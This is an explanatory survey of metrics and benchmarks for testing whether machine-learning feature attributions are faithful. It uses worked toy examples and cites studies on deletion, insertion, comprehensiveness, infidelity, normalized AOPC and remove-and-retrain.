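# Testing whether feature attributions are faithful across data types: metrics, benchmarks and fair comparison

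## What a feature attribution claims and what makes it faithful

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for how much each feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. For a photograph that a model labels "fireboat", the attribution is usually a heat map over the pixels. For a refused loan, it might be three numbers, one each for income, time in the job and savings. People want these scores because nobody can tell from a large neural network's weights why it gave a particular output. A developer who learns which features drove a wrong answer may be able to fix the model, and a clinician can check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must also by law state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors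 actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

All these uses assume that the attribution is faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects the model's behaviour on that input, and it is hard to test.

Judging faithfulness gets harder when the same method has to run on more than one data type, or form of input, such as images, text, tables, time series, audio, graphs, volumes or point clouds (papers often say "modality"). Each data type needs a unit of attribution, the piece of input that receives one score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose units that people can read. They scored words for text and "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels, for images, although the models worked on word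 vectors or on three colour values per pixel. The choice of unit limits what an attribution can express. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches can't convey that the reason was the tint of the whole picture.

### A loan score with three features

Suppose a model scores loan applications by adding twice the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, three times their years in the current job, and their savings in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $40,000, one year in the job and $5,000 saved scores 8 + 3 + 5 = 16. Few people would dispute that income contributed 8, time in the job 3 and savings 5. Each contribution is the coefficient times the value, a calculation practitioners routinely use to debug linear models.

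A coefficient measures how much the score changes when a feature increases, which is different from how much that feature contributed to this applicant's score. Time in the job has the largest coefficient, so another year would raise the score more than another $10,000 of income, yet it contributed the least here. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish attributions that describe how the output responds to tiny changes from those that describe how much each feature added compared with its absence.

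Even in this simple model, someone has to choose what a feature's "absence" means. Income contributed 8 compared with an income of zero. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that instead compares a refused applicant with an approved one. If the approved applicant earns $60,000, has one year in the job and $3,000 saved, and so scores 18, our applicant's income contributes −4, time in the job 0 and savings +2. With the same model and applicant, changing the comparison turns income from the largest contribution in the applicant's favour into the only reason for refusal.

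Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a removed feature needs a replacement value (papers often say "baseline" or "reference"). *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews 26 explanation methods that rely on removing features. Their replacements include zeros, default values, blurring, values filled in by a generative model, and averages over many plausible values. None of these is neutral for every input. For example, if the replacement value for an image is black, a method that multiplies by the difference from black will give a black pixel no credit, even when the model used that pixel to recognise a black cat.

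Suppose the model also includes an interaction, a bonus for a good income in a stable job. The bonus is twice the income figure times the years in the job, so this applicant gains 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 points and scores 24. With zero as the replacement value, there are at least three reasonable ways to score the features.

| What the score measures | Income | Time in job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
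| Points lost when only this feature is removed | 16 | 11 | 5 | 32 |
| Points gained when only this feature is present | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Own points plus an equal share of the bonus | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Removal counts the bonus twice, because losing either feature loses the whole bonus, while scoring each feature alone never includes it. Time in the job scores higher than savings in the first and third rows and lower in the second. Ancona and colleagues prove the general point for several popular methods. These methods agree on a linear model, but on any other model they cannot all be right about every group of features, because one number per feature is not enough to record an interaction.

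Splitting the bonus equally does not settle every case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and zeros as replacement values. Their own method gives all the credit to the first number, because that number limits the output. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each number half. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because once features interact, an attribution can be correct only relative to a stated question.

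### How the main methods get their scores

The methods that need the least computation take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, and often multiply it by the feature's value. The gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered if the output rose with the feature and then levelled off before the feature reached its actual value. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the replacement values to the actual input and multiplying by the difference between each feature's actual and replacement values. Both approaches need a differentiable model and access to its gradients. Words are not continuous, so on text these methods take gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the words.

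Occlusion hides one piece of the input, runs the model again and records the drop in output. It needs only the model's outputs, but it takes one run per piece. The resulting map depends on the size of the piece. On an example photograph, Ancona and colleagues got a map centred on the main subject only when the grey patch was large.

LIME and the Shapley-based methods also work from outputs alone. LIME switches off random subsets of words or super-pixels, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The number of subsets to run doubles with each extra feature, so beyond about twenty features most software estimates the values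 from samples. Tree-based models are an exception because TreeSHAP computes their Shapley values exactly and quickly.

Class activation mapping (CAM) methods use the coarse spatial grid that remains in the late layers of a convolutional image network. Grad-CAM, the best known, weights each activation map in such a layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. CAM methods need a convolutional layer or one with a similar spatial layout, and most also need gradients.

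Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it backwards through the network. At each layer, LRP splits every unit's share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, so that the total stays the same. LRP needs access to all the weights and activations, and a division rule for every type of layer, so an architecture with a new kind of layer needs a new rule.

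Attention maps exist only for models with attention heads, chiefly transformers. An attention head computes weights that set how much each position in the input draws on every other position. An attention map uses these weights as scores, sometimes after multiplying them across layers. Researchers dispute whether these scores count as attributions, because some have found different attention weights that lead to nearly the same prediction.

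These requirements determine which models a method can run on. A table classifier built from decision trees has no useful gradients, convolutional layers or attention heads, so the only listed methods that can run on it are occlusion, LIME and the Shapley methods. Every listed method can run on some image model, but hardly any image model suits them all without changes.

### Faithful and convincing are different things

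Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. They found that many papers conflated the two, which they considered dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

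To show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's decisions. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more persuasive, so they trust the classifier at the right moments and do better at their task. The system would therefore do well in a user study, but its explanations are unfaithful by construction because the highlighted words had no special role in any decision.

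Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or human labels of the "right" features. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already know enough about the model not to need the explanation. Human labels mark the features people consider relevant, which may not be the ones the model uses. For example, an annotator might draw a box around a butterfly, while the model may have learned that this species sits on a certain leaf. An attribution that includes the leaf would then score worse, even though it correctly shows what the model uses.

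Ancona and colleagues give an example of how a heat map's appearance can mislead. For a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. The Integrated Gradients map looks better to a person because an empty centre is a good sign of a zero. When they removed pixels in the order each map ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output more for about the first twenty pixels, and Integrated Gradients' ranking changed it more after that. Occlusion was better at capturing the effect of single pixels and Integrated Gradients at capturing their joint effect, a difference that nobody could have seen from the heat maps.

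### Evidence in place of an answer key

We can check an attribution for the three-feature loan model by reading the model's formula. An ordinary trained network also has a formula, given by its weights, but it is too long to interpret, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against. If the attribution for a photograph of a boat highlights the water, the model may be relying on the water, or the method may have misreported a model that relies on the hull. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish between problems with the model, problems with the attribution method and side effects of altering the data.

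The loan example shows another difficulty, which would remain even if the model were perfectly readable. Suppose one explanation names time in the job as the feature that mattered and another names savings. The comprehensiveness test, which removes each feature in turn, favors time in the job by 11 points to 5. The sufficiency test, which keeps each feature alone, favors savings by 5 points to 3. Both tests are in common use, and Shanklin and colleagues show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified": an attribution has to be accurate, but its scores alone do not determine which claim about the model they represent, so whoever runs the test must decide. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes that decision in its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects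 of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Many ordinary models would fail the last condition because they were never trained on inputs with pieces missing.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed assessing degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than judging an explanation either faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which it goes wrong.

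Researchers use indirect evidence to estimate how faithful an attribution is. The most common method, perturbation, changes features in a fixed model's input and compares the resulting change in output with the attribution, as the widely used deletion and insertion scores do. The altered input may be unlike anything the model was trained on, in which case a drop in output proves little about the feature. Retraining tests address this by removing the highly scored features from the whole dataset, training a new model on what remains and measuring the loss of accuracy. These tests take a lot of computation, and the new model is not the one the attribution described.

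Other experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives the label away, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks the shortcut near the top. This comes closest to having a known correct answer, but the task is artificial. Randomisation checks are much less demanding. They replace the model's weights with random numbers, or scramble the training labels, and test whether the attribution changes. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, produced largely the same maps after its model's weights were randomised, which is strong evidence against it. But Sarpong and Commey stress that a method can pass these checks and still be uninformative.

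Finally, a mathematical proof can cover a whole class of models at once. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the replacement values. This is a useful guarantee about the total, but it only weakly constrains how the total is divided among the features. In the loan example, an attribution that gave all 24 points to savings would also satisfy it.

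## Deletion, insertion and other tests on a fixed model

Most perturbation tests perturb features in the order the attribution ranks them. If the ranking is faithful, removing the highest-scored features should change the model's output a lot, and removing the lowest-scored ones should hardly change it.

### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested their new method, LRP, by flipping pixels in handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They set white pixels to −1 and black pixels to 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 switched its color. They sorted the pixels by LRP score, flipped 1% at a time and recorded the classifier's output. The output for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, and slowly when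 they started with pixels scored near zero.

Blank pixels also mattered. Flipping the highest-scored pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the gaps on the left distinguish the two digits.

Flipping suits MNIST because almost every pixel is black or white. Photographs have no such natural opposite. A grey box hides a flower, for example, but not a grey road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore allowed any way of destroying the information in a region. Their procedure ranks the regions of an image by score, replaces them one after another and averages the drop in output. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

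AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here f is the model's output for the class, x is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with its k highest-ranked regions replaced, and L is the total number of regions replaced. A higher AOPC is better. The final score is averaged over many images.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. They filled squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, stopped after 100 squares (15.7% of the image), and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activations back onto the pixels, came second. Plain gradients came last, and on one dataset they did worse than a random order. All five authors had also worked on LRP, although the test doesn't depend on LRP's rules.

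Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that most image papers now use, deletion and insertion. The deletion score comes from four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the next batch of highest-scored pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

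With n steps and recorded outputs h₀ to hₙ, the area by the trapezoid rule is

(1/n) × (h₀/2 + h₁ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2)

A low deletion score is better because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first, so a large area under the probability curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for the two tests. Insertion starts from a blurred image because restoring pixels onto a plain background creates sharp edges, and the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Deletion uses a constant value because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Such choices can change the results considerably.

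For a single image, deletion and AOPC rank attributions identically if both remove every pixel and use the same replacement value, because deletion measures the area under the model's score curve and AOPC measures the area above it.

Researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number. Samek and colleagues had already defined a very similar measure in an appendix. They removed regions in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. Removing the lowest-scored features first produces the same inputs as insertion, in reverse order. If the replacement value is the same throughout and every feature is removed, their gap therefore equals insertion minus deletion, up to a constant factor.

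Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced RISE, an attribution method that runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the output was high. With ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. Both tests ranked the three methods in the same order here, but their rankings sometimes differ.

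### Redundant evidence can make deletion and insertion disagree

Take a model with four features that are each on (1) or off (0):

f = 0.1 + 0.5 · (x1 OR x2) + 0.3 · x3

The features x1 and x2 might be two words of praise in a film review, either of which is enough to add 0.5. The model ignores x4. All four features are on, so the output is 0.9. The replacement value is 0. Suppose one attribution ranks the features x3, x1, x2, x4 and another ranks them x1, x3, x2, x4.

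| Features removed or added | Deletion: x3, x1, x2, x4 | Deletion: x1, x3, x2, x4 | Insertion: x3, x1, x2, x4 | Insertion: x1, x3, x2, x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Area** | **0.45** | **0.525** | **0.675** | **0.725** |

The first area, for instance, is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.45. The ranking that starts with x3 has the best deletion score of any order, and the one that starts with x1 has the best insertion score.

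The tests disagree because x1 and x2 are redundant. Removing x1 first changes nothing, because x2 still supplies the 0.5. Inserting x1 first into an empty input adds the full 0.5, more than any other feature would except the equivalent x2.

Insertion minus deletion is 0.225 for the ranking that starts with x3 and 0.200 for the other. The first ranking scores higher only because the difference weights the two tests equally, and reporting only the difference hides that the two tests favored different rankings.

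To get the best insertion score, an attribution would have to score x1 and x2 differently, even though the model treats them identically. The best insertion order puts x3 between them, whereas a sensible attribution would give x1 and x2 equal scores and place x3 above or below both. The Shapley values are 0.25 for x1, 0.25 for x2, 0.3 for x3 and 0 for x4, which gives the order with the best deletion score.

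Real images show a similar trade-off. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that maps with sharp peaks did better on deletion, while spread-out maps did better on insertion, since each step then adds more of the supporting detail. RISE accordingly did best on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), RISE scored 0.44 to 0.55 on insertion across four networks, and the paper's new method scored 0.31 to 0.37.

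Both papers argue that deletion is the more relevant test. The first few steps have the most influence on either score, and in deletion those steps stay close to a real image, whereas insertion begins with an artificial one. This argument is reasonable, but each paper uses it to discount insertion, the test on which RISE beat the paper's own method. The four-feature example also shows that, near the original input, deletion misses any feature that has a working substitute.

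Deletion scores in different papers may come from different tests. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that researchers typically delete all the pixels, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Research on text usually asks about a set of selected words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, defined two tests for rationales:

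comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selected words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the selected words alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the words the model used should lower its confidence. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it measures how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only the selected words.

An attribution scores every word, so the tester must choose how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues selected the k highest-scored words, with k set to the average length of the human-marked rationales in that dataset. The choice of k can determine the result. In the four-feature example with k = 1, selecting x3 gives better comprehensiveness than selecting x1 (0.3 against 0), but selecting x1 gives better sufficiency (0.3 against 0.5). With k = 2, x1 and x3 are the top two features in both rankings, so the rankings tie on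 both tests. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also proposed averaging each score over selections of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. They called this version AOPC as well and reported the scores of a random ranking for comparison.

In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether an article on a clinical trial reports that a treatment had an effect. Medical doctors had marked the relevant passages. Attention weights matched the doctors' markings far better than gradients did, scoring 0.506 against 0.016 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement. But removing the words with the most attention did not lower the model's confidence. The drop in confidence (comprehensiveness) was −0.002 for attention, −0.001 for a random ranking and 0.046 for gradients.

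Redundancy could explain part of this, since a long article may state its finding several times. But repetition should not hurt a method on sufficiency, and attention did no better than a random ranking there either. For this model, attention looks plausible but unfaithful. Gradients scored −0.138 on sufficiency, which means the model was more confident when it was given a few selected words than when it was given the whole article. This odd result suggests that the shortened inputs affected the model in ways that have little to do with the explanation.

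### Tests that use the size of the scores

The tests so far use only the order of the scores or, for a single k, which features are in the top k, so multiplying every score by ten would not change any result. An attribution can therefore pass them all and still be badly wrong about how much each feature mattered.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the sizes, which they called infidelity. It draws a random perturbation I, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. Multiplying these amounts by the attribution scores φ and adding up the results gives a predicted drop in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual drop:

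infidelity = average over I of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every change exactly.

Infidelity depends heavily on which perturbations the tester draws. In the four-feature example, occlusion scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is switched off, which gives 0, 0, 0.3 and 0. If the test also switches off one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 by construction. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.031, because they predict a drop of 0.25 for x1 when the output doesn't change. If the test switches off three features at a time, the Shapley values still have an infidelity of 0.031, but occlusion's rises to 0.125 because its scores of 0 for x1 and x2 miss the drop of 0.5 that comes from losing both. With two features at a time, the methods tie at 0.042.

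Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features. It corresponds to occlusion when the perturbations set single features to zero, and to the Shapley values when they set random groups of features to zero with certain probabilities. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which attribution method scores best. For images, they suggest removing whole squares, because a model loses little information when scattered pixels disappear.

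Faithfulness correlation, which some papers call μ-fidelity, is less strict. The tester repeatedly picks a random set S of n features, replaces them, and records both the drop in output and the sum of their scores. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which Shanklin and colleagues write as

Corr over S of [f(x) − f(x without S), Σ φⱼ for j in S]

A correlation of 1 means that the sums rose and fell in exact proportion to the drops. The correlation tests the relative sizes of the scores but not their absolute size, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. In the four-feature example, removing one feature at a time gives a correlation of 1 for occlusion and 0.49 for the Shapley values.

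| Test | What it uses from the attribution | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Order of the features | Higher |
| Deletion | Order of the features | Lower |
| Insertion | Order of the features | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, for one k | Which features are in the top k | Higher |
| Sufficiency, for one k | Which features are in the top k | Lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Relative sizes and signs | Higher |
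| Infidelity | Actual sizes and signs | Lower |

### Directed Prediction Change, a test without random sampling

Infidelity is an average over random perturbations, so two runs can give different results. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) measured this on photographs of skin lesions. The estimates for different attribution methods overlapped so much that telling them apart took a large number of perturbations, and they used 640.

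Removing features in ranked order needs no sampling, and it works for attributions that compare a feature with its replacement value. It can fail for local attributions, which describe how the output responds to small changes. In the loan model, the coefficients are a correct local attribution, and income has a coefficient of 2 points per $10,000. If the replacement value is an average income of $60,000, replacing our applicant's $40,000 with it raises the score by 4 points, as the positive coefficient predicts. Under the usual test, removing a highly scored feature should lower the output, so this rise counts as a mistake.

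Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects for the direction at each step:

DPC = sign of the feature's score × sign of the change to the feature × change in output

For our applicant, all three terms are positive and the result is +4. For someone earning $80,000, the replacement lowers both the income and the loan score, so the two minus signs cancel and the result is again +4. The sign of the result now always distinguishes correct predictions from wrong ones. Iselborn and colleagues then run the removal in both directions and measure the gap between the curves, as Samek and colleagues did, but give more weight to the early steps.

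They tried seven attribution methods with different settings, 4,744 combinations in total, on the skin images and on a table of home-loan records. For each dataset they trained a linear model and a neural network. The gradient exactly describes a linear model's local behaviour, yet it scored barely better than random scores on the uncorrected test. With DPC, it scored clearly better than the other methods. DPC also needed much less computation. On the skin images it used 40 model runs and took about 10 minutes on average, while infidelity used 640 runs and took 82 minutes.

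Iselborn and colleagues say that DPC measures the same property as local infidelity, which uses small random changes. Their evidence is mixed. Without LIME, the rank correlation between the two tests was between −0.42 and −0.71 on the four models (a negative correlation means the tests tend to agree, because low infidelity is good). Across LIME's many settings, it was −0.83 and −0.64 on two models, but −0.07 on a third and +0.70 on the fourth, where the tests mostly disagreed about which settings were better. Iselborn and colleagues blame infidelity, which gave many settings almost identical values and ranked LIME explanations that scored every feature near zero below explanations that were actively wrong. They may be right, but this can't be confirmed without knowing the correct ranking of the settings.

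DPC also ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order and sign, so unlike infidelity, it can't detect an attribution that exaggerates every effect tenfold. It is less accurate on images, possibly because each step changes many pixels at once, raising some and lowering others, and the test keeps only the sign of their sum. It seems a good way to compare many settings of a local method on tabular data, but it does not replace infidelity when the size of the scores matters.

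### Why raw scores mislead when models differ

Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that their scores were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older network, and thought this natural because ResNet50 classifies better. Insertion scores were better for ResNet50, but all four attribution methods they tested had better deletion scores on VGG16. Neither result shows which network had the more faithful maps, because the scores depend on the model as well as the attribution.

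*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens with two linear models. Each has four features, all switched on, and an output of 1. The first model's features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's contribute 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. These contributions are known exactly, so we can test a perfect attribution for each model. Removing the features from the highest-scored to the lowest and averaging the drops in output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both attributions are equally faithful, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features, so the output falls sooner.

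The best reachable comprehensiveness also depends on how features interact. Edin and colleagues tried every possible feature order on two other models that combine pairs of features. The best score was 0.6 when either feature in a pair was enough, as with x1 and x2 above, and 0.925 when the model needed both, because removing one feature then destroyed the effect of the pair.

Their solution is to place each score between the worst and best scores that any order could reach for that model and input:

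Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The perfect attributions for the two linear models now both score 1. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the form given here.) Edin and colleagues rescale sufficiency the same way. They calculate it by removing the lowest-scored features first, so a good attribution should score near 0.

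Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because an input of just 12 words has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News, a dataset of news articles, needed 1,000, possibly because some words mattered only in combination. With five, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, and one of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about ten minutes.

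They applied this to twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.8 for one model and only 0.3 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the second model but poor for the first.

Normalising changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On those short reviews, explanations from DecompX, which traces contributions through every layer of a transformer, had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.51 for one model and 0.61 for another. After normalisation, the first model scored 0.84 and the second 0.69. Edin and colleagues measured the overall effect with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

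| Dataset and test | Ranking of models, raw against normalised | Ranking of attribution methods, raw against normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, comprehensiveness | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Yelp, sufficiency | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| AG News, comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| AG News, sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SNLI, sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The two film-review datasets showed the same pattern as Yelp. Sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was the only case in which the ranking of models changed less than the ranking of methods.

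Methods mostly keep the same order after normalising because, for one model and one input, it rescales and shifts every method's score in the same way. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because normalising changes how much each input counts. Researchers can therefore usually skip the extra computation when they compare methods on a single model, but not when they compare models, even ones that differ only in the random seed used for training.

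Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw AOPC scores between models, often to argue that a new way of training made a model easier to explain. They did not rerun those studies, so we don't know how many of the conclusions would change after normalisation. Some differences between models survive normalisation and may be real. For example, on longer Yelp reviews, DecompX scored 0.75 for one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another.

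Normalising does not reconcile tests that disagree. In the four-feature example, no attribution can get a perfect score on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ranking that starts with x3 gets a perfect normalised comprehensiveness of 1 but a sufficiency of 0.18, where 0 is perfect. The ranking that starts with x1 gets a sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.73.

A deeper objection is that a perturbation test can itself serve as an attribution method, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone can search for the order with the best score, as their beam search does, and call that order the explanation. A high score may then mainly show that a method hides features the same way the test does. The best and worst orders also come from the same masked texts as the raw scores, so if the model behaves strangely when words are missing, that will affect the normalised scores too.

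## Replacing removed features, or retraining without them

All the tests in the previous section run a model on inputs with pieces missing. Few models were trained on such inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution because they are unlike the training data. If a tester blacks out part of a photograph and the model's output falls, the model may have lost information it relied on, or the black patches themselves may have caused the drop.

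The second effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of them correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet50 trained on photographs altered in the same way got 63.53% right, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. Missing information can explain only about 13 points of the original model's 76-point drop, and the rest came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

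This matters more because it may affect attribution methods unequally. A gradient map tends to scatter its high scores over many separate pixels, while Grad-CAM highlights one smooth region, and a network may handle scattered missing pixels much better than a single missing region, or the reverse.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution and called their test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It has four steps:

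1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. For each percentage, train a new model of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy is better because it means the attribution identified pixels the new model needed for accurate predictions. Every image used to train the new model contains the mean colour, so that colour is no longer outside its training distribution.

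They ran ROAR on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), with 18 attribution methods and five new models for each setting. They also tested two rankings that ignore the model, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image. Any method that describes the model ought to beat both. The table gives the new models' accuracy, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels were removed.

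| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

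The three best-known methods all did worse than random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, did no better. On Food 101, models retrained without the pixels it ranked highest still reached 83.14% accuracy, almost as high as on intact photographs. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

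Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why such similar methods performed so differently. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, and that squaring an ordinary map, which discards the signs of its scores, made it slightly better than random. Later work has followed up both observations, and both lines of work raise doubts about ROAR.

### The retrained model is a different model

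An attribution describes one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a different model, retrained after pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if the new model's accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

Their own test case shows the weakness of that reply. They made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and added a common source of noise to all 16. They then ranked the features as badly as possible, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They counted this as a success for ROAR.

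But a linear model fitted to such data generally also gives weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to estimate and subtract the shared noise. The original model depended on those 12 features, and its accuracy fell partly for that reason. A new model doesn't need them, which is a fact about the data. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, makes the same distinction and describes ROAR as more a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

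When features are redundant, ROAR can give a faithful attribution a bad result. Suppose a network recognises a bird species by its beak, although the feet would identify it equally well. A faithful attribution gives the beak a high score and the feet a score near zero. After ROAR removes the beak from the images and trains a new network on them, that network learns to use the feet. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution gets a bad result. Removing the beak without retraining would have shown the original network's dependence on it through a drop in accuracy.

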